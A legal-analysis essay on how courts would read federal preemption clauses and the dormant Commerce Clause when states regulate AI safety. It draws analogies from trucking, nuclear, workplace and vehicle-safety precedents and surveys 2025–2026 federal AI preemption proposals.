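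Lower courts adjusted quickly. According to the law firm Butler Snow, the Eleventh Circuit acknowledged in a decision of 11 June 2026 that its earlier rule against such claims no longer holds. The test from the Columbus case is probably still valid. The Supreme Court did not apply it to Montgomery's claim, but that claim rested on a duty that judges had developed, so there was no legislature whose motives a court could examine.

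### What a court would ask of an AI law

If Congress preempted state market rules for AI but preserved states' "safety regulatory authority" with respect to AI models, a court would very probably read these words as courts have read the trucking exception.

A court would have to decide whether a state AI law protects safety at all. This was easy in most trucking cases, so courts have not needed to define "safety" fully. A rule aimed at preventing deaths or injuries would clearly qualify, and a ban on biased hiring software probably would not. It is much harder to predict how a court would treat a rule against psychological harm, because the trucking cases offer little guidance.

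A court would also examine why the legislature acted. Supporters of an AI bill may talk about jobs, privacy or the power of large companies as well as accidents. Under the Vail decision, these other aims would not invalidate the law if the concern about safety was genuine. But a sentence about safety at the top of the bill would not be enough to show that it was, and reasons the state's lawyers came up with after a company sued would count for little. A legislature would do well to gather evidence of the danger before it votes.

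Courts do not require a strong connection between a rule and safety. A state could regulate a danger before anyone had been hurt, and it could apply the rule only to the largest companies, as Vail could restrict the busiest carriers and still let garbage trucks and buses into the malls. But Vail's officials had decades of experience with their streets and had seen near misses. A court would have less reason to defer to a legislature with no comparable experience of an AI hazard. It would also be suspicious if the state exempted local companies or required every company to buy its safety tests from one favored firm.

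What Congress names after "with respect to" could decide many cases. Congress might preserve safety authority over AI *models*, over AI *systems* (the complete products built around models) or over *uses* of AI. The table gives a rough prediction of whether three imaginary state rules would fall under each version.

| State rule | "AI models" | "AI systems" | "Uses of AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer must test a model for dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Probably | Uncertain |
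| A manufacturer must put a stop button on an AI-controlled warehouse robot | Uncertain | Yes | Probably |
| A hospital must check a diagnostic tool's error record before buying it | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The case for the hospital rule is strong in every column because of *Montgomery*. A hospital choosing an AI tool is much like a broker choosing a trucking company, and a duty to choose carefully "concerns" the thing chosen. The stop button is a harder case under "models". The Supreme Court relied on the trucking statute's definition of "motor vehicle", and if an AI statute defined a model as the trained software alone, a company could argue that the button concerns only the robot. The testing rule is harder to defend under "uses", because the developer must run the tests before any customer uses the model. The state could reply that the broker's duty also arose before any truck had moved,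 but still concerned the trucks that would carry the goods.

States would lose the most if the exception and the preemption clause covered different things. If Congress preempted state laws on the *development* of models but preserved states' safety authority only over the *uses* of models, the exception would save few of the preempted laws, even if states had passed them out of sincere concern for safety.

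Courts would also look at the rest of the statute. Kavanaugh read the trucking exception broadly in part because brokers otherwise faced almost no safety rules. If Congress gave AI developers substantial federal safety duties in the same act, developers could argue that a narrow exception would leave no such gap. If it gave them none, the state would have a stronger argument for a broad reading.

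## Laws that reserve safety to the federal government: nuclear power, workplaces and vehicles

Under the trucking statute, a state can save its rule by showing that the rule is about safety. Under some other federal statutes, the same showing defeats the rule because a federal agency is in charge of the hazard. The clearest example is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In the leading case under that Act, California had to justify its halt on new nuclear plants with reasons other than fear of radiation.

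### California's halt on nuclear plants

Used nuclear fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had no permanent place to store it. Power companies kept it in pools of water beside their reactors, and the pools were filling up. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

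Under the Court's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government had taken over "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from a few powers it had expressly given to states. The states kept their traditional control over electric utilities, including what they charge and whether a new plant is needed. California had argued that a state could refuse new plants until the federal government satisfied the state's safety concerns. The Court rejected this argument because a ban based on safety would fall inside the federal field and contradict the judgment of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that construction could continue while work on waste disposal went on.

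The ban survived only because the Court accepted that its purpose was economic. Without somewhere to send its waste, a reactor could fill its storage pool and have to shut down, which made nuclear power an unpredictable investment. A committee of the state legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic". It also pointed out that the bill's condition was whether the federal government had chosen a disposal method, not whether the method was safe. A ballot measure that California's voters rejected the same year would have made the state judge safety for itself.

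The utilities had some reason to doubt this account. The ban had grown out of the ballot measure, it did not mention the cost of disposal, and a companion law openly referred to public health and safety. The Supreme Court admitted that the evidence could be read in different ways but declined to look for California's true motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The search would also have been pointless, since states had kept enough power over electricity to block nuclear plants one at a time on economic grounds.

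An economic purpose does not protect every state rule. California could decide whether to allow another reactor, but not how thick its walls should be. The Court said that a state could not regulate how a nuclear plant is built or run, even for reasons unrelated to safety, because the NRC has exclusive authority over those matters.

### The dispute over legislators' motives

The Court returned to motive 36 years later, in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, 119 million pounds of ore in southern Virginia, but state law banned uranium mining. The NRC does not regulate mining on private land. Its authority begins when a company mills the ore into usable uranium and stores the radioactive leftovers, called tailings. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about milling and tailings, and had banned mining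 to prevent them.

Virginia won by six votes to three, but no opinion had majority support. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption generally depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He thought that a search for motives would do real damage, because courts could uphold only one of two identical state bans and legislators would learn to hide their reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), an advocacy group, quoted his warning that federal courts would also have to let lawyers question state legislators and governors under oath.

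Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, agreed that Virginia should win but thought Gorsuch had gone too far. She reasoned that because Congress had left private mining unregulated, the state's reasons for banning it were irrelevant. She thought the Court had been right to ask about motive in the California case, because the federal government closely regulates the construction of nuclear plants.

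Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, argued in his *Virginia Uranium* dissent that a state could evade federal authority by regulating a neighboring activity, and that the only way to detect this is to ask why the state acted. California had offered an economic reason for its ban, but Virginia, at that early stage of the case, had offered no reason other than the safety of milling and tailings.

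Emily Hammond concluded in *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* (SCOTUSblog, 2019) that the role of motive remained open. The opinions do partly agree, however. Even Gorsuch distinguished the California case instead of rejecting it, reasoning that a closer look at purpose is more defensible when a state comes near a core federal power. A state law that directly regulates what a federal safety agency regulates is therefore likely to face questions about its purpose. Such questions are much less likely for a state law about an earlier step that Congress left unregulated.

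Courts look at motive in trucking cases too, but there a safety motive helps a law survive. The town of Woodbury lost because the Second Circuit compared its stated reasons with what its officials had said and written over several years, and did not believe the town's claim to be protecting safety. The Supreme Court was easier on California in the nuclear case, where the state won because the Court took its stated purpose of protecting electricity customers as given. A state cannot count on that deference, since the Court was much less trusting in a case about workplaces.

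### A law with two purposes

In 1988 Illinois began to license people who worked with hazardous waste. The stated aims of its statutes were "to promote job safety" and "to protect life, limb and property". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, already had training rules for the same workers. Both governments required 40 hours of instruction, but OSHA required three days of supervised field experience, while Illinois required crane operators to have 4,000 hours, or about 500 working days.

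A trade association of waste companies sued. The trial court largely sided with Illinois because the licenses protected the public as well as workers, and better-trained operators would cause fewer accidents. The Supreme Court disagreed 5–4 in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992).

The federal statute lets a state take over workplace safety if the Secretary of Labor approves its plan. About half the states had done so, but Illinois had not. It argued that it needed approval only to replace the federal rules, not to add to them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that Congress meant employers to face one set of rules, federal or state. Illinois lost even though its rules had the same goal as OSHA's and a company could comply with both by giving its crane operators the longer training. The four dissenters thought a state should be free to add stricter rules whenever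 an employer could obey both.

The Court then held that a state requirement counts as a workplace safety rule if it "directly, substantially, and specifically regulates occupational safety and health", even if it also serves another purpose, such as protecting the public. Otherwise a state could regulate workers as strictly as it liked by announcing another purpose. The Court therefore considered the law's effects as well as its declared aims.

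The word "specifically" protects general laws. The Supreme Court said that traffic and fire safety laws would usually survive even if they had a direct and substantial effect on workers, because they "regulate workers simply as members of the general public". For example, a speed limit protects a delivery driver but applies to everyone on the road.

That line is harder to draw when a law concerns a dangerous machine used mostly at work. An industry group challenged New York City's detailed rules for cranes. According to the Second Circuit, the trial court recognized that the rules directly and substantially regulated worker safety on a subject OSHA covered, but upheld them as general laws. The trial court gave considerable weight to the view of the Department of Labor, which supported the city. The Second Circuit affirmed the decision in 2013. A falling crane can kill passers-by, but so can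 a badly run hazardous waste site, and it is not obvious that the two cases are consistent. The department's support probably helped the city considerably.

The workplace statute also preempts less state law than the nuclear one, because it displaces state rules only on issues for which OSHA has set a standard. In 2009 the Tenth Circuit reversed a ruling that federal workplace law preempted an Oklahoma law protecting employees who kept guns in their cars in company parking lots. OSHA had no standard on workplace violence, so the state law neither supplemented nor conflicted with a federal standard. Under the nuclear statute, a state cannot regulate radiation safety at a reactor even if the NRC has not yet addressed a particular danger.

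### Why people could still sue

A state that is barred from writing safety rules may still let injured people sue. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and in 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died in a car crash that year, and her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, over the contamination. A jury awarded about $500,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

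In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), Kerr-McGee argued that $10 million in punitive damages regulates nuclear safety as effectively as any rule, and that the California decision had reserved such regulation to the federal government a year earlier. Five justices held that the federal statute did not bar the award.

Their main evidence was how Congress had dealt with lawsuits. In 1957 companies were reluctant to enter the industry because one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded by requiring insurance, promising federal money to cover further claims, and capping total liability at $560 million per incident. The cap would have made little sense if injured people had no right to sue under state law. Congress had also created no federal remedy for them, and the Court found it hard to believe that Congress would have left them with no remedy at all without saying so.

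The reasons for excluding state regulators also applied less strongly to juries. Federal officials had told Congress in 1959 that states were unlikely to be ready to handle the technical questions because they were so complex. That is a reason to avoid having 50 state licensing offices, but it does not justify denying compensation to someone hurt by plutonium.

The decision awkwardly left Oklahoma's legislature unable to set a radiation standard while letting a jury punish a company for failing to meet the jury's own standard of care. A critique titled *Silkwood vs. Kerr-McGee Corporation* called the reasoning inconsistent with the California case. The Supreme Court acknowledged a tension but said that Congress had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was". In 1990 it let a laboratory technician at a nuclear plant bring a state claim against her employer, saying that the claim was not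 motivated by safety and that its effect on safety decisions at nuclear plants was not direct and substantial enough to bring it within the federal field.

### Floors and ceilings

Lawsuits can still undermine a federal safety rule, and the Supreme Court has had to decide when they do. That depends on whether the federal standard sets only a minimum or also a maximum, which is often unclear from the standard itself. Congress wrote similar statutes for cars and boats. Each has one clause that displaces differing state standards and another that preserves common-law liability. Three cases show how the Court has applied these statutes to injury suits.

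Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and she claimed that Honda had been negligent to leave it out. Federal rules had required carmakers to put automatic restraints in only some of their 1987 cars, and let them choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. The Transportation Department had deliberately chosen to introduce a mix of devices gradually so that it could learn which worked best and avoid a public backlash against airbags. A state duty to put an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan. The clause that preserved common-law liability did not save Geier's suit, because the Court would not read it to protect suits that conflicted with federal objectives.

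The result was different where a federal agency had decided not to regulate. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995, and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them, partly because it lacked evidence for a single design that would suit all boats. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court unanimously let the suit go ahead because the Coast Guard had not concluded that boats were better off without guards or that states should not impose their own rules.

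The third case, *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), resembled *Geier*, but the Court let the lawsuit proceed. Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. Members of her family who had lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules had let Mazda choose either kind of belt for her seat, but the Court found that preserving this choice was not an important aim of the rule. Regulators had allowed lap belts mainly because they thought the better belts would cost too much for the benefit in those seats. Agencies weigh costs whenever they set a minimum standard, so if a cost judgment were enough to block a lawsuit, almost every federal minimum would become a maximum.

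A federal rule that gives companies a choice therefore blocks stricter state requirements only if the regulator's safety policy depended on keeping that choice open. Suppose a federal agency let AI developers test models with either their own staff or outside evaluators. If the agency allowed both because it wanted to compare the results, a lawsuit claiming that every developer must use outside evaluators would probably fail. If it allowed both only because outside testing was expensive, the lawsuit could probably proceed. The agency's explanation when it issued the rule would matter a great deal, and so would its position in court. The federal government supported Honda in the airbag case and the Williamson family in the seat belt case, and both won.

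### How an agency turned a labor rule into a safety rule

A federal agency can have still more influence if Congress lets it review state laws. California requires employers to give most workers a half-hour meal break on shifts longer than five hours and a ten-minute rest for about every four hours of work. Drivers and installers who delivered appliances for Penske, a logistics company, sued, saying they had not received these breaks. Penske argued that the trucking statute preempted the rules because breaks would affect its routes and reduce the number of deliveries each driver could make.

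In *Dilts v. Penske Logistics* (2014), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the workers. The break rules applied to employers across the economy and did not set carriers' prices or routes. Penske might have to hire more drivers, but higher costs alone did not make the break rules market rules, so the workers did not need the trucking statute's safety exception.

Trucking companies then turned to the Secretary of Transportation's power to void state laws "on commercial motor vehicle safety" that have no safety benefit or burden commerce too heavily. The Supreme Court had mentioned this power in the Columbus towing case. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which exercises it, had refused in 2008 to review California's break rules, reasoning that they covered workers in many industries and so were not rules about vehicle safety.

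In December 2018 the agency reversed its position. It now asked whether a state rule covered the same subject as a federal safety regulation. It decided that California's break rules did, because federal rules already limited drivers' hours and required a half-hour break within eight hours. It therefore classed the California rules as safety rules. It found that they offered drivers no safety benefit beyond the federal ones, and that more frequent stops would worsen a shortage of truck parking and impose large costs. California could no longer enforce its break rules for truck drivers covered by the federal hours limits.

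The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 2021. The drivers' union and California argued that a labor law covering the whole economy was not a vehicle safety law, which had been the agency's own view for ten years. The court deferred to the agency's new reading because it was reasonable and the agency had explained the change. The 2014 ruling had found the same break rules too remote from prices and routes to count as market regulation, and no judge had to find that ruling wrong for the agency to block the rules in 2018 as vehicle safety regulation.

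Such a change of classification would be harder to defend now. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, although it did not reopen earlier decisions that had relied on such deference. A court reviewing the same decision today would have to decide for itself what "on commercial motor vehicle safety" means. But Congress can still expressly let an agency decide which state laws to allow, and courts would generally respect that choice.

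### A federal regulator for frontier models

Serious arguments support putting the federal government in charge of frontier AI safety. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal agencies can attract the necessary technical experts more easily than states can, especially to study risks such as AI helping people develop chemical or biological weapons. They compare this with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. They also warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck for new inventions.

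If Congress gave one federal agency exclusive authority over the catastrophic risks of frontier models, a state law requiring safety tests for the same risks would almost certainly be preempted, even if the state required more testing than the agency and developers could easily do both. A statement at the top of the law that it aims to prevent mass deaths would be strong evidence against it because it would place the law in the federal field, whereas such a statement helped the town a little in Vail.

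Adding a second purpose would probably not rescue the law, even if the legislature said that its tests also protect consumers or the state's economy. The Illinois licensing laws had a genuine second purpose and were still preempted. The California nuclear ban is a better model, but only for a different kind of law. A state could refuse permits for new data centers until the power grid could supply them without raising household bills. That rule would probably survive, because it would have an economic purpose and would not tell a developer how to build or test a model. If Congress had left data center construction unregulated, *Virginia Uranium* suggests that even a ban based on fear of AI might survive. That is less certain, because three justices would have examined the purpose of Virginia's ban and the Court's membership has since changed.

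Congress could also copy the workplace statute and preempt state rules only where the agency had issued a standard. State testing laws would remain in force until the agency issued one on testing, and a state might be able to keep its own program with federal approval. The table compares the two versions, assuming Congress does not address these state laws by name.

| State law | One agency has exclusive authority over frontier safety | Federal standards displace state rules issue by issue |
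|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release, where a federal testing standard exists | Falls | Falls, unless the agency approves the state's program |
| Safety tests before release, where no federal testing standard exists | Falls | Stands |
| A halt on data centers to protect electricity customers | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| A fire code that covers every building, including data centers | Probably stands | Probably stands |
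| A negligence suit by someone a model has injured | Probably stands | Probably stands |

Congress could expressly bar the negligence suit, or a developer could argue, as Honda did, that the suit would interfere with a deliberate federal policy. Otherwise, the precedents favor the injured person, especially if Congress created no federal right to compensation.

The answers in the "exclusive authority" column depend on Congress creating such a regime. Courts held that nuclear safety was reserved to the federal government partly because the technology had been a federal monopoly until 1954, and because Congress then required federal licenses for reactors and nuclear materials. By contrast, private companies built frontier models without any license. If Congress imposed only a few reporting duties and didn't mention preemption, a court would probably not infer that Congress had reserved the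 whole subject to the federal government. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues that Congress should match the scope of preemption to the policies it adopts. On his view, a federal frontier safety program could justify displacing state laws on the safe development of those models, but not state laws on self-driving cars.

Even the safer predictions could be wrong if a federal AI agency had the power to review state laws. The agency might decide that a state's bias audits or child protection rules count as model safety rules because its own tests cover some of the same behavior. The break rules were meant to give workers rest, but truck drivers lost them when a federal agency decided that they were safety rules.

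## How courts treat state safety laws when Congress has not acted

A company can challenge a state AI law even if Congress has not preempted it. The Commerce Clause of the Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred from it that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It has no written safety exception because judges developed it without a statute, but they have been especially reluctant to strike down safety laws.

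### Discrimination, reach and burden

States violate the dormant Commerce Clause most clearly when they favor their own businesses. In the 1930s, for example, New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price and barred out-of-state farmers from undercutting it. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the ban.

Few state AI laws openly discriminate in this way. A law also does not discriminate merely because every company it burdens is in another state. Maryland barred oil producers from running gas stations, although no oil producers were based in the state. The Court upheld the law in 1978, partly because out-of-state chains that did not produce oil could still compete there. A state with no large AI developers could rely on that decision.

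Companies also object to extraterritorial laws, which regulate what people do in other states. Even a law that treats everyone alike and regulates only conduct within the state can fail Pike balancing, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona order requiring a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes inside the state. To comply, the company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need.

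### Mudguards and long trucks

Two trucking cases show how much a safety purpose helps a state defend a law in court. In the 1950s Illinois required trucks to carry a new kind of mudguard that curved around the rear wheels. At least 45 states allowed the ordinary straight flap, and Arkansas required it, so a trailer traveling through both Illinois and Arkansas had to change mudguards on the way. The change took two to four hours and involved welding, which was extremely dangerous if the trailer held explosives.

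The rule also disrupted the transfer of loaded trailers between trucking companies, because a trailer from a company that never worked in Illinois might lack the required guards. Such transfers made up more than 60 percent of the business of five of the six companies that sued. None of the six drove more than 7 percent of its miles in Illinois.

Illinois said the curved guards kept debris off other drivers' windshields. The trial court found they were no better than straight flaps and created new hazards, because they trapped heat around the brakes and could fall off on the road.

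In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court said that safety measures carry a "strong presumption of validity", but it struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks because the rule made it hard for trucks to move between Illinois and states with different rules. The Court would have upheld the rule if the only problem had been its cost of $30 or more per vehicle or the disputed evidence about safety. It added that a new safety device might be so compelling that the state requiring it need not give way, but it found the evidence for these mudguards far too weak.

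A similar dispute arose over Iowa's length limit, which barred the 65-foot double trailers that every other state in the West and Midwest allowed. A trucking company had to use smaller trucks in Iowa, haul the two trailers through separately or drive around the state. At oral argument, Iowa's lawyer told the Supreme Court that both sides agreed Iowa should win if its limit was "properly viewed as a safety measure".

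After a 14-day trial, the judge had found the long doubles as safe as the 55-foot single trailers that Iowa allowed. The doubles were more likely to jackknife, but they were easier to maneuver and threw up less spray. The ban might have caused accidents, because smaller loads and detours made trucks drive more miles, some of them in neighboring states.

Six justices voted against Iowa in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.* (1981), but they disagreed on why. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four of them, weighed the safety evidence against the burden on interstate commerce and found the safety benefit illusory. He also gave Iowa less deference than usual because its exemptions favored Iowans. For instance, cities on the state line could adopt a neighboring state's longer limit, and Iowa truck manufacturers could ship trucks 70 feet long. The governor had also vetoed a bill to allow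 longer double-trailer trucks, partly because it would help out-of-state trucking firms at the expense of Iowa's citizens.

Justice William Brennan, writing for himself and one other justice, thought judges should not decide whether a rule really makes roads safer, as long as lawmakers had evidence that made the rule rational. He voted against Iowa because he concluded that the state's real aim was to discourage through traffic. The three dissenters, led by Justice William Rehnquist, objected that Powell's approach would make "an empty gesture" of the presumption in favor of safety laws. Five of the nine justices therefore wanted judges to leave the safety question mostly to lawmakers, which helps a state that regulates AI out of genuine concern for safety.

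### What the pork case left of the doctrine

In 2018 California voters banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, even if the farm was in another state. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on other states. Two farming associations sued, and estimated that compliance would raise the cost of producing a pig by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state farmers, since California's farmers had to obey it too.

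In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. Justice Gorsuch explained that the older decisions behind this argument, including the one about New York milk, concerned states that manipulated prices to protect local interests. He noted that many ordinary laws, from income taxes to environmental rules, change what people do in other states. An Illinois securities law that the Court struck down in 1982 was different, he wrote, because it directly regulated deals that took place wholly outside the state, while California regulated only pork that companies chose to sell in California.

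The justices split over Pike balancing.

| Justices | Could a court weigh the costs against the benefits? | Had the producers described a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the lower court |

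Six justices thought courts could weigh the law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial. The pork producers lost because only four justices held both views. Gorsuch saw no legal way to compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objections to cruelty. He also thought the burden was not substantial, because farmers could change their methods, separate the pork meant for California or stop selling there. Roberts answered that the pork market was so interconnected that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply.

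A law about physical safety could be more exposed to balancing than the pork law was. Barrett objected to weighing moral judgments against money, but said she would have let the case continue if a court could have compared the two. Courts can more easily compare deaths and injuries with costs, as they did in the truck cases. If the justices kept to their views, a company facing a similar burden might get five votes to let its challenge to an AI safety law go to trial, though the state would start with the presumption in its favor.

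The pork decision is hard for lower courts to apply. Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers interviewed in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, says they may have to follow the four justices who found no substantial burden, although five disagreed. A meat processor and farmers who oppose a similar Massachusetts law argued in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the decision still causes "nationwide confusion".

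It is also unclear how far the truck cases apply to AI. Gorsuch treated them as part of a special line of decisions about interstate transport, and remarked that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI also differs from pork because its development and use involve much more interstate commerce. That is a fair point about the market, but it doesn't make AI comparable to interstate transport. A state that sets conditions for selling a model to its own residents does not stop the model from reaching customers in the next state.

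### "National market, harmful use"

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture firm that invests in AI companies, holds that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. Some federal bills draw a similar line between developing AI and deploying it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) set out the firm's position in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. Their main targets are Colorado's 2024 act, a California bill on automated decisions called AB 1018, and New York's RAISE Act, not yet signed by the governor, which would require certain developers to write safety protocols. They argue that such laws impose high costs on small developers in other states and bring little local benefit.

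The courts in these cases did not distinguish between regulating how a product is made and regulating how it is used. California could make humane production a condition of selling pork in the state, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. Illinois and Iowa lost because their rules disrupted traffic for almost no proven benefit, not because they regulated equipment instead of bad driving. A state could therefore probably require a developer to test a model before offering it to the state's residents, even if all the training and testing happened elsewhere.

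Perault and Ramaswamy also overstate how much the pork case supports them. They write that Roberts and the three justices who joined him would have invalidated California's law, but those justices would only have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the lawsuit could continue.

The wording of a state law matters more than whether it regulates development or use. Mezzina contrasts California's ban on selling certain pork with a hypothetical ban on raising pigs inhumanely if their meat later reaches California. The hypothetical ban would regulate the farm directly, and he thinks it would still raise serious constitutional questions. William Jay, another of the lawyers, sees a similar problem in AI laws that forbid a developer to deploy a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer, suggests that a state court might avoid the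 problem by reading such a law to cover only deployment within the state.

Courts still strike down state laws for being extraterritorial. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit did so in 2025 with a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales outside the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy have a better argument about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and adapt. Gorsuch's opinion relied on farmers' freedom to leave the California market. The publisher of an open model can't reliably leave New York, because anyone can download the model elsewhere and use it in New York. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can block users by location.

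Defenders of state laws emphasize that companies can comply with different states' laws. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, starts with an early internet case in which a federal court struck down New York's restrictions on online adult content because websites could not tell which visitors were in New York. Websites now can, and AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy laws. The essay concludes that the Justice Department's task force for challenging state AI laws, announced in January 2026, will need concrete evidence of excessive burdens, not general complaints about a patchwork of laws. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States* similarly argues that the Supreme Court's pork decision, *National Pork Producers Council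 v. Ross*, is a sign that the dormant Commerce Clause is unlikely to become a tool of deregulation.

These replies are persuasive for most AI services but less so for open models, which a publisher cannot recall or adjust state by state. The mudguard case also supports the states, because a truck could not meet the Illinois and Arkansas rules at once, whereas a developer can usually satisfy two states' testing laws by meeting the stricter one. A developer would have a much stronger case if one state required a safety feature in an open model and another prohibited it.

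### The missing evidence

In the truck cases, judges could compare braking, spray, repair times and miles driven. To weigh an AI law in the same way, a court would need to know what compliance costs, how much of that cost falls outside the state, and whether developers have delayed or withdrawn products. It would also need to know how often the harm the law targets occurs, how much the law reduces it, and whether a less burdensome rule would work just as well.

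Judges almost never have such data, as Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) acknowledge in *The Evidence Gap*. They wrote the paper shortly after the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's act, partly on these grounds. The cantaloupe decision gave judges no method for measuring either side, and judges cannot tell from the words "clearly excessive" whether $3 of cost is too much for $1 of benefit. Companies know their own costs best, but they may fear that regulators will punish them for complaining.

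The figures in the firm's 2025 article show how thin the evidence is. The article cites a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. This suggests that small companies might also suffer more under an AI law, but the study didn't measure the effects of one. The article also cites an official estimate that AB 1018 could cost local government agencies in California hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Those costs would fall on Californians, and four justices in the pork case said that higher prices paid by the residents who adopted a law do not count as a burden on interstate commerce.

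Benefits are even harder to measure for laws meant to prevent catastrophes. Trucks crash often enough to produce statistics, but a state cannot wait for enough AI disasters to compare rates. It would have to rely on tests of what models can do, smaller incidents and expert testimony. Pike balancing also counts *local* benefits, and most of the people such a law protects may live elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* criticizes states for using high stakes to justify burdening the rest of the country, and quotes a New York sponsor who wanted to keep the whole world safe. A state's lawyers would do better to stress that the law protects the state's own residents, which is a local benefit even if others share it.

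Ramaswamy and Perault propose that legislatures publish estimates of costs, benefits and alternatives with every AI bill, and review the results every six to twelve months. They also want to let companies report their costs anonymously. They accept that better records would help some state laws survive.

Until such records exist, the lack of evidence will probably help the states. A challenger has to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a court weighs that burden against the law's benefits, and courts start with a presumption in favor of safety laws. A state law requiring safety tests for frontier models offered to the state's residents would therefore probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge today. This prediction is fairly firm for companies that control access to their models, but much weaker if the state tried to punish the publisher of an open model who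 had forbidden its use there.

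## Where the federal AI proposals draw the line

That prediction would hold only until Congress acted. Since 2025 the White House and members of Congress have made several proposals to override state AI laws and, more recently, some that would leave those laws in place. None is known to contain a safety exception like the one for trucking. Several proposals of 2026 separated the development of AI models from their use, and the bills of December 2026 would let states set stricter requirements than the federal ones.

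### From a freeze to a list of exceptions

The ten-year House moratorium covered laws "regulating" AI, whatever their purpose. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any rule about AI, broadly defined. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws, such as a ban on fraud, and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, laws that facilitated AI. A state could have cut the paperwork for testing self-driving trucks but not added a safety rule for their software.

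Senate negotiators later cut the term from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for child safety, but only for laws that put no undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Any rule strict enough to change what a company does burdens it somewhat, so a state relying on an exception would have had to expect a lawsuit.

Preemption had more support in the Senate than the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank, argues that the moratorium failed because of how its sponsors had fitted it into a budget bill, not because almost every senator opposed the idea. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring it back, and supporters later tried to attach preemption to a must-pass bill.

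President Trump next issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, *Zooming in on AI*, 2026). In it he told his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws at odds with his policy. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state government's own purchases and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other subjects as well.

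These exceptions are defined by subject rather than by purpose. A state rule to protect children from chatbots would qualify, but a rule requiring tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons would not, although it guards against far more deaths. In the Maine tobacco case, the Supreme Court refused to add public health to the trucking statute's list of exceptions. It would probably also refuse to add to a list like Trump's if Congress enacted one.

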